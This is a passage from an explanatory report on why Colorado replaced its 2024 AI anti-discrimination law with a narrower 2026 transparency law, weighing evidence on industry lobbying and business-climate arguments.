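# Lobbying and business-climate arguments in Colorado's rewrite of its AI law

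## The two Colorado laws and the dispute over why one replaced the other

Colorado has passed two laws on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions about people, and the second replaced the first before the state had enforced it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which lawyers call the Colorado AI Act, aimed to keep AI systems from discriminating against people who seek work, loans, housing, insurance or health care. It made the businesses that build and use such systems responsible for looking for discrimination. Its replacement, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. The new law still gives people notice, an explanation and a chance to object, but it drops the duties to search for discrimination and guard against it.

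Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez sponsored both laws. Republicans who had stayed off the 2024 bill co-sponsored the 2026 one, and its supporters gave conflicting reasons why the state needed it.

### What the 2024 law required

The 2024 law applied to consequential decisions, meaning those with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident gets education, employment, a loan, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal help, or on what terms. An AI system was "high-risk" if it made such a decision or was a substantial factor in making it. Legislators defined a substantial factor broadly, as something an AI system generates that assists in the decision and could change the outcome. Software that sorted applicants would therefore count even if a person signed every rejection letter.

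The harm at issue was algorithmic discrimination, meaning the use of an AI system that results in unlawful different treatment or impact based on race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. Senate President James Coleman, a sponsor of the 2026 law, described an older form of the problem when that law was signed. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), he recalls applying for a job and hearing nothing, then applying again two weeks later as James instead of Rashad and getting it. Software can produce the same result without reading a name if it has learned to prefer something that is less common in one group than another.

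To illustrate how the law would have applied, suppose a Denver company with 400 employees advertises for a warehouse supervisor. It licenses software that compares each application with the records of past hires and scores it out of 100, and a recruiter phones only applicants who score above 70. The software marks down gaps in employment, which more women than men have in this applicant pool. One applicant, a Colorado resident who spent six years at home with children, scores 41 and is rejected.

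Under the 2024 law, the software vendor is the developer and the employer is the deployer. Beforehand, the vendor would have had to give the employer documents summarizing the training data, describing the software's known or reasonably foreseeable limitations, explaining how the vendor had evaluated it for discrimination before sale, and giving instructions for monitoring the scores. The vendor would also have had to publish a statement of which high-risk systems it sold and how it managed the risk.

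The employer's duties were heavier. It would have had to maintain a risk-management program that was reasonable in light of a recognized standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. It would also have had to write an impact assessment of the scoring software and renew it at least once a year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment had to analyze whether the software posed a known or foreseeable risk of discrimination and record what the employer had done about it. Someone should have noticed the employment gaps during this assessment. A careful employer would probably have compared men's and women's scores, though the law did not prescribe that test or any other.

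Beyond these specific tasks, both businesses had a general duty to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. An employer that took reasonable care would not automatically have broken the law if its software still turned out to be biased. A business that had completed the specific tasks was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption.

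Before the decision, the employer would have had to tell the applicant that an AI system would play a substantial part in it, and give her a plain-language description of the system and a contact address. After rejecting her, the employer would have had to give her the principal reasons, including how and how much the score had contributed, what type of data the software had processed and where the data came from. She could then have corrected wrong personal data and appealed the decision, with human review if technically feasible.

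If the employer discovered that the software had discriminated, it had 90 days to notify the attorney general. The vendor had a similar duty and also had to warn every other customer it knew of. Only the attorney general could enforce the 2024 law, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it. Employers with fewer than 50 full-time staff could skip the risk program, the impact assessment and the website statement if they met certain conditions, including not training the software on their own data. They still had to give applicants the notices and the appeal.

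### The same application under the 2026 law

The 2026 law drops the term "high-risk" and regulates automated decision-making technology, meaning tools that process personal data to produce outputs such as scores, rankings or recommendations. The law covers a tool when it materially influences a consequential decision, which means its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. A score that determines who gets a phone call clearly meets both conditions. The law also names job applicants among the people it protects.

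The vendor must still give the employer documentation, though less of it: intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data, known limitations, and instructions for use and human review. It no longer has to explain how it evaluated the software for discrimination. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the software, and a prominent notice or link near the application form is enough.

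Most of the applicant's rights begin when she is rejected. Within 30 days, the employer must send her a plain-language description of the decision and the software's part in it. The employer must also give her a simple way to request the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. She may ask to correct inaccurate data, such as a record of eight years at home instead of six, but she cannot demand a correction to her score of 41, because the right does not cover opinions, predictions or scores.

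She may also ask for a person to reconsider the decision. The 2026 law describes this review in more detail than the 2024 law did. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the decision, must look at the relevant primary evidence, and may not default to the software's output. But the employer has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a company with 5,000 applicants for one post may well argue that reviewing each rejection would not be reasonable.

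The replacement law doesn't require anyone to look for the pattern in the employment gaps. It drops the impact assessment, the risk program, the duty of reasonable care and the report to the attorney general. Rodriguez complained to a Senate committee that negotiators had "whittled down" the bill to "no testing, no requirements", as Woodruff (2026) reported in *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*. The bill does lack testing, but it requires correction and human review, which could get this applicant her telephone call. Those requirements would not help other women with the same gap who never asked.

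A person who suspects sex discrimination can still sue under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, an older statute that both laws left in place. In such a lawsuit, the 2026 law requires the court to divide fault between the vendor and the employer according to their share in the violation. The attorney general remains the only enforcer of the 2026 law's own duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a business 60 days to fix any fixable violation before taking enforcement action, unless the business broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

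### From signature to replacement

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the 2024 law but warned that it created a "complex compliance regime" and called for amendments, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guide *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Almost immediately afterwards, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser, whose office was to enforce the law, signed a letter promising to revise it. The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* reports that talks between business and consumer groups failed twice in 2025 and that legislators postponed the law's start date to gain time.

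| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 17, 2024 | Polis signs the 2024 law, with a start date of February 1, 2026 |
| August 2025 | A special session of the legislature moves the start to June 30, 2026 |
| October 2025 | Polis convenes a working group to draft a replacement |
| Mid-March 2026 | The working group releases its draft |
| May 1, 2026 | Rodriguez introduces the draft, with few changes, as Senate Bill 26-189 |
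| May 7, 2026 | The Senate passes the bill, 34-1 |
| May 9, 2026 | The House passes an amended version, 57-6 |
| May 12, 2026 | The Senate accepts the House amendments and passes the bill again, 34-1 |
| May 14, 2026 | Polis signs the 2026 law |
| January 1, 2027 | The 2026 law takes effect |

The official bill history, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), shows that the final bill went from introduction to signature in less than two weeks. It could move that fast because the working group had already negotiated its terms, in meetings that were not fully public. The legislature adopted the group's proposal nearly verbatim, according to another law firm's account, Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026).

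The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, a statewide business group, recommended that Polis convene the working group, and its president, Loren Furman, sat on it. The Colorado Technology Association, a trade group whose president is Brittany Morris Saunders, had pressed for changes for two years and was central to the negotiations. Labor and consumer groups also took part. Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, a member of the working group, testified for the bill and urged legislators not to change the compromise.

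The votes show a change in the politics. LegiScan's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists nine sponsors for the 2024 law, all Democrats, and a 28-7 Senate vote on final passage. In 2026 only one senator voted no, though some of the yes votes were grudging. Representative Javier Mabrey, a Denver Democrat, told the House that the bill did "nowhere near enough" to protect people, but he voted for it because some regulation was better than none. Rodriguez said of the outcome that "everybody lost and everybody won."

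Weiser's department has been writing the rules that the 2026 law calls for. It issued an interim draft on October 6, 2026, with a statement that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that such a statement does not bind later enforcement decisions and asked for a twelve-month grace period after the final rules. The start date has not moved, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave it as January 1 in the November 20 column *A view from DC*. Weiser is now governor-elect, so a successor will handle most of the enforcement.

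Senator Lisa Frizell of Castle Rock, the best-known Republican critic of the 2024 law, was assistant minority leader during the 2026 session, according to the Colorado General Assembly's page *Senator Lisa Frizell*. The Senate minority leader was Cleave Simpson of Alamosa, whom Republican senators had chosen in June 2025, as CPR News reported in *State Sen. Cleave Simpson picked to lead Colorado’s Senate Republicans* (2025). CBS News' reports from May 2026 disagree on this point. *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle* calls Frizell the minority leader, while the outlet's report on the signing gives Simpson that title. Frizell won the post on November 14, 2026, according to Pagosa Daily Post's *Colorado Senate Republicans Elect Senator Lisa Frizell Minority Leader* (2026). Both senators sponsored the 2026 law.

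Rodriguez told the Senate business committee on May 5, 2026 that the 2024 law could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies were spending to influence AI policy. Frizell told CBS that the law signaled that Colorado was "not open for business" and had already driven away some technology companies. Others have cited the data company Palantir's move to Florida as proof. A third explanation, which Rodriguez also offered in part, is that the Trump administration's opposition to state AI rules and the 2024 law's defects would have forced a rewrite anyway.

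## The case that industry money defeated the 2024 law

At the May 5, 2026 hearing where Rodriguez made his claim about money, he also told colleagues that with what people had spent on the topic, the legislature could probably have added a wing to the Capitol and "built us our own ballroom". He was apparently joking about the ballroom President Trump was adding to the White House. Woodruff, who covered the hearing for the news site Colorado Newsline, also quoted the words "massive amounts of money" but paraphrased the rest of Rodriguez's claim, that the law cannot withstand what technology companies are spending. In its headline, Newsline wrote that the money "doomed" the law, but that word does not appear in any of the remarks it quoted.

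Rodriguez gave the committee a second reason at the same hearing. He presented the new bill as a response to the Trump administration, which had "decided to go a different direction on regulating AI", and he did not say which reason mattered more. He also had to explain why he was carrying a bill that scrapped much of his own law, which gave him a motive to blame the other side's money. Still, few people had seen more of the negotiations than he had.

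### How lobbying could have beaten the law

Industry money could have defeated the law even if no one bought a vote, because businesses can also defeat a law by postponing it, outnumbering its defenders, and tiring out its sponsor.

Delay mattered because the 2024 law was not yet in force, and opponents needed to win in only one legislative session before it took effect. No rejected job applicant had yet used the law to get a decision reversed, so nobody could testify at the Capitol that it had helped them, but businesses could already describe what preparing for it would cost.

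*In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) made this argument days after the August 2025 special session. Oduro wrote that moving the start date from February to June 2026 gave the industry another legislative session in which to weaken the law or have it repealed. Simon, in *Colorado’s AI Act*, read the same delay as a defeat for the industry, because it had gained four months when the sponsors were already offering three, and had won no exemptions or narrower scope. He expected the law to be hard to undo in 2026, since it had survived every attempt so far. The legislature repealed it in May 2026. Oduro's forecast was more accurate, but its accuracy does not establish that lobbying caused the repeal.

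According to the Axios Denver analysis behind Axios' *Big Tech wins in delay of Colorado's AI transparency bill* (2025), more than 100 companies and organizations hired roughly 150 lobbyists to shape Rodriguez's bill in the special session. The session lasted six days, and the legislature has 100 members. Senator Julie Gonzales, a Denver Democrat, told the Senate that all 35 of its members had witnessed "the stunning brunt of AI leverage". Most of the people available to explain the bill were working for a client, and legislators who have only a few days to judge a clause about software liability will rely on whoever is available.

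The most interesting part of the argument is that the industry wore down the law's sponsor, Rodriguez, who was hard to bypass because he controlled the Senate calendar as majority leader. Before the special session, he told Axios' *Colorado debates AI law ahead of special session* that he was willing to compromise but now believed that opponents asking for changes just wanted "to kill my policy". He called their demands "much ado about nothing" and did not want to debate AI in the special session, which he thought was too short for such a "messy" debate. Polis had put the law on the agenda anyway. When the talks collapsed that month, Rodriguez settled for the delay and told reporters that a compromise had become "impossible". Nine months later he introduced the replacement himself and told the committee that he was not happy with it. If this reading is right, the industry could get a weaker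 law without outvoting Rodriguez, by prolonging the fight until he preferred that law to another year of fighting.

Representative Brianna Titone, a Democrat who sponsored the 2024 law with Rodriguez, made a similar charge about what opponents wanted. In spring 2025 the sponsors tried to meet the industry's complaints with Senate Bill 25-318, which would have eased the law, but it failed. Richard's *Tech industry outcry stalls Colorado’s AI law* quotes her saying afterwards that the industry was "more interested in trying to get the law to go away altogether". After the special session she added that technology companies "didn't want to be responsible for the products that they make".

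Testimony from the Colorado Technology Association fits her charge well. The association disliked the 2024 law, yet its president testified against the bill that would have softened it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's record of the May 5, 2025 hearing. The association explained its aims differently, saying it wanted the start date moved to 2027 at the earliest to leave time to address what it called serious concerns. A group that hopes for a long delay has little reason to accept modest changes, so its opposition is consistent with both accounts.

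Others in the industry were easier to satisfy. Kelly Kinnebrow, a Boulder psychologist who developed an AI platform, had testified against the 2024 law but told Richard that she preferred the 2025 bill because it had clearer exemptions for a startup the size of hers. Polis treated the complaints as sincere. His order calling the special session cited "widespread agreement that changes need to be made" to lower the costs for government and business.

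### What Colorado lobbyists have to disclose

Colorado's lobbying records are more useful for finding out who lobbied on a bill than how much they spent on it. According to the Colorado Secretary of State, professional lobbyists, lobbying firms and state agencies' lobbying liaisons must file reports, but the clients who pay for lobbying do not have to. The office's *Lobbying Guidance Manual* (2020) defines a professional lobbyist as someone who is paid to lobby, so a volunteer who testifies against a bill does not appear in the lobbying records.

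A 2019 act, summarized in the Colorado General Assembly's *HB19 1248*, gives lobbyists 72 hours during a legislative session to notify the state after they agree to work on new legislation or take a new position on a bill. The usual positions are supporting, opposing, amending and monitoring. A client that is monitoring a bill is following it without asking for anything.

Lobbyists also report what their clients pay them, and journalists add up those payments to get statewide totals. The money is hard to assign to a single bill, however, because a client commonly pays one fee for work on everything that concerns it. Lobbyists' own expenditures are also hard to assign, since the Colorado Secretary of State's (2025) file lists the amount, date and purpose of each payment but no bill number. Axios' *Capitol Pulse* reported that the Colorado Bankers Association and the Colorado Hospital Association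 each registered more than 2,000 positions on bills in the 2024 session. Both lobbied on the AI law that year, but an outsider cannot tell how much of their lobbyists' time it took up.

The lobbying statute, as given in the Colorado Secretary of State's *C.R.S. Title 24 Government*, also does not require an organization to name its members, donors or coalition partners. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, therefore counts as one client however many companies belong to it. Some groups voluntarily name their partners. The American Innovators Network, which hired a lobbying firm for the August 2025 session, lists the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the startup investor Y Combinator and the AI company Scale AI among its partners in *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation*.

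Lobbying disclosure also covers the governor's office only partly, which matters here because Polis pushed for changes from the day he signed the 2024 law. A 2026 bill would have required people who lobby for the governor to register every year and report bill numbers and positions every month, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Lobbyist Regulation*. Polis vetoed it on May 29, as LegiScan's *Lobbyist Regulation* (2026) records, about two weeks after he signed the new AI law.

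### Who lobbied, and for what

The counts below come from state lobbyist filings on four bills: the 2024 law, the spring 2025 attempt to ease it, Rodriguez's August 2025 rewrite and the 2026 law. Variant spellings of a name count as one client, and each client's position is generally the last one its lobbyists recorded. The bill-tracking website FastDemocracy reproduces the filings, including those for 2024 in *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), those for spring 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025), and an early list for August 2025 in *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025).

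| Bill | Clients | Supporting | Amending | Monitoring | Opposing | Split or no position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 24-205 (the 2024 law) | about 92 | 1 | 40 | 31 | 11 | 9 |
| SB 25-318 (spring 2025) | about 95 | 1 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 4 |
| SB 25B-004 (August 2025, early list) | 24 | 4 | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| SB 26-189 (the 2026 law) | no count available | | | | | |

In 2024, Consumer Reports, the nonprofit best known for testing products, was the only client whose lobbyist recorded support for Rodriguez's bill. Every other organization with a lobbyist on the bill wanted changes, opposed it, took no position or monitored it. This imbalance supports his complaint more strongly than any evidence about money does.

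Only eleven groups opposed the bill outright, though. They included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the Consumer Technology Association and several local chambers, but also a union of locomotive engineers. One of the eleven, the Trimpa Group, is a lobbying firm that other lobbyists named as their client. Another, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, recorded its opposition on May 24, 2024, a week after Polis had signed the bill.

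The largest group, those registered as "amending", is the hardest to interpret because the term covers both clients that want a stronger bill and clients that want a weaker one. Google, Microsoft and Salesforce registered this way in 2024, and so did the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado. Amazon and Meta each had some lobbyists who filed as amending and others who filed as monitoring.

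The dates of the filings suggest that lobbying influenced the 2024 bill before it passed. A House committee amended the bill on May 4. Within days, lobbyists for the insurer Cigna and for Tesla had switched from amending to monitoring, and those for the labor federation Colorado AFL-CIO and a Teamsters local had dropped their opposition. They may have won enough changes or run out of time to seek more, and the filings do not show which.

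The first two rows of the table suggest that the number of lobbying clients did not decide the outcome. Roughly as many clients lobbied on the bill that became law in 2024 as on the bill that died in 2025, so many lobbyists had already failed to stop Rodriguez once. In May 2025 the industry could not even get a delay. By Simon's account, a filibuster by Titone was enough to prevent one.

The best reply is that lobbyists had little time in 2024. Rodriguez introduced the bill on April 10, and it won final passage on May 8. Most clients registered in mid-April or later, and the U.S. Chamber registered on May 7. Over the next two years, lobbyists had time to study the law, brief legislators and return each session. A count of clients also doesn't measure effort, because a lobbyist who reads each new draft for a client fills in the same form as one who spends every day in legislators' offices.

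Seven lobbying clients recorded opposition to SB 25-318 in spring 2025, and only Cigna recorded support. The opponents included the Colorado Technology Association, T-Mobile and Verizon, but also the Colorado Association of Chiefs of Police and the Colorado Plaintiff Employment Lawyers Association, whose members represent workers. The employment lawyers and the technology companies probably disliked the bill for opposite reasons, so the number of opponents is misleading without their names.

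The filings also suggest that Woodruff's phrase "technology companies" is too narrow. Even counting delivery and travel apps along with software makers and their trade groups, about 18 of the 92 clients in 2024 were technology companies. About 25 were insurers or health care organizations, and others included banks, airlines, retailers and colleges. These other organizations mostly use AI systems rather than sell them, and the 2024 law's heavier duties fell on users. If organized interests weakened the law, they included hospitals and insurers as well as Google and Amazon.

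No comparable count exists for the 2026 law. The 72-hour rule applied to that session too, but the bill's record has no lobbyist filings attached. The witness list from the May 5 hearing is a partial substitute. The ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition and the Community Economic Defense Project all testified for the bill, according to the Colorado General Assembly, as did Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. The committee then approved it unanimously. But testimony for a finished compromise is weak evidence of who pressed for it, and an advocacy group may support a reduced law because it fears getting no law at all.

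### The 150 lobbyists

The Axios figure changed as other people repeated it. In *The big winner of the special session?*, Vince Bzdek, executive editor of the Colorado Springs newspaper The Gazette, wrote that "the tech industry hired 150 lobbyists" and that they therefore outnumbered legislators by 50. Axios's count covered everyone who hired a lobbyist on the bill, not just the tech industry, and Bzdek's own column also mentions health care companies among the clients.

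At most nine of the 24 clients in the early filings were technology companies or groups that represent them, including Microsoft, eBay, Amazon and TechNet. The others included United Airlines, mortgage lenders, a health insurers' association, the Colorado Municipal League and an association of counties. Four clients backed Rodriguez's bill: the ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado AFL-CIO, and the Colorado Organization for Latina Opportunity and Reproductive Rights along with its action fund. AARP, which represents older Americans, also testified for it, according to the Colorado General Assembly. Bzdek therefore counts some lobbyists who worked for regulation as part of the pressure against it. The list dates from the start of the session and covers only about a quarter of the clients that Axios later found, so the technology industry's final share could have been higher or lower.

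Axios's figure of 150 lobbyists could also be noticeably too high if it counted firms and their employees separately. In the spring 2025 filings, rural Bent County appears to have had eight lobbyists monitoring SB 25-318, but they were apparently a single team, made up of the firm HB Strategies and the people and associates who file alongside it. The same eight names appear again for Crowley County, IBM, the dental insurer DentaQuest and the National Association of Theatre Owners. Counting every row would give forty lobbyists for what appears to be one team with five clients.

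Some other bills attracted more lobbying clients. In spring 2026, before Rodriguez introduced SB 26-189, Axios' *The most lobbied bills at the Colorado Capitol this session* found that more than 200 companies and organizations had hired lobbyists to track a worker-safety measure, House Bill 26-1054. Nine other bills had each drawn more than 100. The most-lobbied bills also included one to offer tax breaks to data centers and another to restrict them, so technology companies had other lobbying to pay for. By number of clients, the 2024 law and its proposed repair, with 92 and 95, fall just short of the ten most-lobbied bills of 2026, and the August 2025 rewrite would be roughly level with most of them.

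The speed of the lobbying stands out. Legislators introduced SB 25-318 on April 28, 2025, and a committee killed it on May 5. By then, almost all of the about 95 clients that lobbied on the bill had registered. Clients lobbying on the August bill registered within six days. Many of the lobbyists were probably already on retainer and only had to add a bill to their list, but few of the people the law would have protected could organize as fast.

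### What the money came to

There is no public total for what technology companies spent to change the 2024 law. The nearest figure is for all lobbying in Colorado. Axios, citing The Denver Post, reported that the state's lobbyists received a record $69.6 million in the 2023–24 fiscal year, more than double the sum a decade earlier. That covers every client and every issue, from oil and gas to property taxes. The fiscal year ended in June 2024, so the figure includes lobbying on the law's passage but almost none from the two years of delays and negotiations that followed. Rodriguez may well be right that the amounts were massive, but these records can't confirm it.

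Some of the industry's influence may have cost very little. Bzdek credited much of it to Polis, a former technology entrepreneur who had vetoed a bill on AI-powered rent-pricing software in June 2025. Axios reported that Polis shared venture capitalists' worries about the 2024 law when he signed it. Companies do not have to spend heavily to persuade a governor who already agrees with them, and Polis could call a special session and put the law on its agenda. High spending may also partly reflect political weakness. Bzdek suggested that business groups may spend more on lobbying because Democrats hold all the major state offices and few of those officials come from the business side.

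Election money is easier to trace, and little of the documented spending could have affected the rewrite. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch*, which tracks technology money in politics, counts $976,000 from AI-focused political action committees in Colorado's 2026 elections, all in one race. It also counts $139,877 in direct contributions from the AI industry. Axios' *AI leaders pour millions into 8th District primary* (2026) reported $5.5 million in television advertising by outside groups with ties to the technology industry. The totals differ at least partly because Axios included groups that do not focus on AI, such as the Latino Victory Fund.

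Those advertisements supported Manny Rutinel, a Democratic state representative running for Congress, and attacked his opponent, Shannon Bird. Rutinel favors AI regulation, which Axios gave as the apparent reason for the donors' interest, and he co-sponsored the 2026 law. The largest known sum of technology-linked election money in Colorado therefore supported a candidate who favors regulation, in a federal race. Most of the public information about that spending came out after Polis signed the 2026 law, and the Axios report appeared on June 24, nearly six weeks after the signing.

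The industry's campaign money for state races went mainly to other states. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) listed eight states, not including Colorado, where AI-funded super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, had concentrated their state-level spending by August 2026. A watchdog group's library held more than 175 of the committees' advertisements for federal and state candidates, and most did not discuss AI. As with lobbying, no total exists for advertising about the 2024 law.

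Money can influence legislators before anyone spends it in their state. By the end of 2025, the industry had super PACs with more than $100 million and was paying for advertising campaigns worth millions, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. Andreessen Horowitz, a partner in the American Innovators Network, also backed Leading the Future, the best known of these super PACs. A Colorado legislator facing reelection could plausibly have noticed this spending and decided in May 2026 not to become a target, but this is a guess about motives. Rodriguez and Titone's public complaints were about lobbying and control over the drafting of bills.

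## The case that the 2024 law drove businesses away

In May 2026, Lisa Frizell told CBS News that the 2024 law would discourage technology companies from coming to the state and that it "actually ran some off". She attributed both effects to the message the law sent about the state. In the remarks CBS quoted, she did not name any company or mention the cost of impact assessments or any other duty in the law.

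Her two claims need different evidence. Reporters can usually identify a company that left Colorado and find out when it went, but a company that considers Denver and chooses Austin may never tell anyone in Colorado that it was looking. The law could therefore have deterred more companies than it drove out, and it would still be almost impossible to count them.

Founders, investors and trade groups had been making a longer version of this argument since spring 2024. They said the law would cost too much to obey, was unclear about which companies it applied to, and exposed companies to liability for what their customers did. They also thought it would deter founders and investors, including some it did not cover.

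### Costs, definitions and liability

Many of the detailed complaints come from meetings of the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, a 26-member panel that Rodriguez chaired in 2024, a year before Polis convened the working group. Jon Nordmark told the panel that his company, Iterate.ai, could not afford to comply because it would have to know everything its customers did with its technology, which they use to build and train their own AI systems. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that the company had about 100 employees and had just hired its first staff accountant.

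Seth Sternberg, a task force member who runs the Boulder home-care company Honor, said that large technology companies could cope because they had "1,000 compliance people", but that small ones were "existentially scared for their lives". The large companies were calmer. Microsoft's Ryan Harkins called the law's general approach "not a bad place to start", and Ryan Hagemann of IBM thought the law was in relatively good shape. Hagemann also said that the startups' worries were not unreasonable, because the law required documentation that many small companies had never had to produce. His statement is stronger evidence than the startups' own testimony because IBM still supported the law.

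Kyle Shannon, a Denver startup founder who had testified against the law, wrote in an opinion column for The Colorado Sun (2026) that it burdened companies with "expensive annual audits", extensive reporting, and fees for legal and technical experts. By audits he probably meant the yearly impact assessments, which a company could write itself. He also blamed the law for helping to start a "tech-exodus" but, like Frizell, named no company that had left.

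A company can respond to these costs without leaving Colorado. Sternberg pointed out that an employer who rejects applicants without using AI faces no appeal and never has to explain how it trained its human managers. The cheapest response might be to stop using the software. Zoe Argento, a lawyer at the employment firm Littler, said companies were already cutting back on AI in states with tough rules and called Colorado's law "uniquely burdensome", according to The Sum & Substance's *Business leaders plead for changes in state’s new AI law*. If she was right, the law could have slowed the use of AI in Colorado and reduced AI developers' sales without driving out any employers.

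Soona, a Denver company with 110 employees that makes product photographs for online sellers, illustrates the complaint about definitions. Its chief executive, Liz Giorgi, asked three attorneys whether using AI to enhance a picture of a health care device counted as providing a health care service, and got three different answers. After some debate, a member of the task force told her that it did not.

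Luke Swanson of Ibotta, a Denver shopping app company with 850 employees, similarly worried that cash rebates might count as financial services. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, replied that the law clearly did not cover digital discounts. Swanson answered that a shopper who received no offer could still accuse the company of discrimination. Scherer complained afterwards that the founders "kept talking about things that the law does not cover".

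He was probably right about the rebates, since a decision counted as consequential only if it materially affected someone's access to a service such as a loan. But a company that misreads a law still has to pay for advice, and it may delay a product while it waits. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force accepted part of the complaint. Its report listed the definition of "consequential decisions" among the issues where people agreed that the concerns were valid but had not agreed on how to fix them.

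Meghan Pensyl, policy director of the software trade group BSA, told the task force that a developer might be held liable for a system that a customer had changed against the developer's advice. In the hiring example, the vendor could be held liable after the employer retrained the scoring software on its own biased records.

Rodriguez was unsympathetic to such complaints and called the law's presumption of reasonable care "a get-out-of-jail-free card". Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado objected to the presumption because it would make redress harder for people to get. Rejected applicants also could not sue under the law, so companies' legal exposure was narrower than some testimony implied.

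Companies had more reason to worry about liability in August 2025, when joint and several liability was one of the main disputes in the special session. Under this rule, a court can make one party pay all the damages even when another shares the fault. The Sum & Substance's *Rodriguez introduces new AI bill, drawing kudos from business and consumer groups* quotes a participant who called liability "the hardest part to figure out" for both sides. A developer following the debate could reasonably have feared that the replacement would be harsher than the 2024 law.

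### How a law can do harm before it starts

Apart from the cost of preparing for it, the 2024 law would have burdened businesses only once it took effect, which it never did. The effect Frizell described could begin as soon as Polis signed the law, before any enforcement, because people choose a business location with the years ahead in mind. A founder who signs a five-year lease in 2025 cares about the rules in 2028, and an investor cares about what a company will be worth when they sell. Even a founder whose software makes no decisions about people might take the law as a sign of what the legislature would do next.

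Adam Burrows, who cofounded Range Ventures, a venture capital fund that concentrates on Colorado technology companies, said in 2024 that he would have to advise companies developing and using AI to move their headquarters out of the state. Burrows wanted the law changed, so he had a motive to sound alarmed, but a fund that specializes in Colorado would also lose something if its companies moved away.

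Trade groups worried about Colorado's reputation from the start. The Denver Metro Chamber (2024) testified against the bill, warning that untested rules would make the state "an outlier". In a letter to the task force, the tech industry group Chamber of Progress (2025) said the law, which was not yet in force, had "already created significant uncertainty" for Colorado companies. The letter is dated 2025 but must have been written in December 2024, because the task force had to report by February 2025.

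The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), which grades states on scorecards, wrote to Polis that Colorado's approach to AI would likely affect the state's future grades (CTA, 2025). The more opponents of the law publicized their claim that Colorado was a bad place for technology companies, the more founders elsewhere would hear it, so some of the damage to the state's reputation may have come from the campaign against the law.

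The signal also matters to Frizell's case because moving its headquarters would not have freed a company from the law. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Takes Lead in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* explained that the law could cover companies "wherever located" that dealt with Colorado residents. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law* added that most of the duties applied even if nobody used the AI system in Colorado. Opponents complained about this reach in a letter that the think tank TechFreedom (2025) published before the special session, warning that entrepreneurs outside the state would face pressure to comply.

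A company that moved to Texas but kept its Colorado customers would therefore have gained little relief from compliance costs or liability, though its managers might still have moved because they expected worse laws to follow. Swanson made a more practical threat, saying that Ibotta would probably focus its future hiring outside Colorado. An employer that considers fewer Coloradans makes fewer of the decisions the law was meant to regulate.

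### The Democrats who asked for a delay

Responses to Frizell's warning did not follow strict party lines. Within weeks of the signing in May 2024, about 200 technology executives and investors had complained to state officials, according to The Colorado Sun (2024). Colorado Politics (2024) reported that they expressed "collective concern" in a letter to the governor. Just afterward, in June, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez promised to revise the law.

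A larger group of Democrats wrote to the legislature on May 5, 2025, asking it to delay the law until January 2027. Polis and Weiser signed again, joined by Denver Mayor Mike Johnston, U.S. Senator Michael Bennet, and U.S. Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen. They wanted time for a law that would protect people without "driving business away from our state", according to The Denver Gazette's *Gov. Jared Polis, Democrats press for delay in implementation of AI law*. Rodriguez did not sign this one.

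The letter had almost no chance of success in that session. A Senate committee had killed SB 25-318 a few hours earlier, at Rodriguez's request, and it was the last day to introduce a bill that could still pass. The committee never considered Rodriguez's amendment to delay the law until April 2026 or a Republican's amendment to delay it until January 2027.

Complete Colorado (2026) reported that Bennet, Neguse and Pettersen asked for changes again during that summer's special session. It also quoted an analyst at the Independence Institute, a free-market think tank, who said that the mayors of Denver, Aurora and Colorado Springs had spoken out too. Weiser called the law "really problematic" at a conference that August. Broadband Breakfast's *State AG Warns Colorado AI Bill Could Drive Innovation Out of State* (2025) attributes a warning about lost business to him, but the line it quotes about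 pushing jobs to other states came from the investor Dan Caruso, who shared the stage. Weiser's complaint was partly about procedure. He said that the bill had moved so fast that nobody had consulted him, and that he first discussed it with the technology community after Polis had signed it.

These Democrats had no partisan reason to call a Democratic law bad for business, so they are better witnesses than Frizell on whether the fear was real. They may still have been repeating what executives told them. The passages The Denver Gazette quotes from the May letter describe a risk and give no example of a company that had already left.

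### The April 2026 open letter

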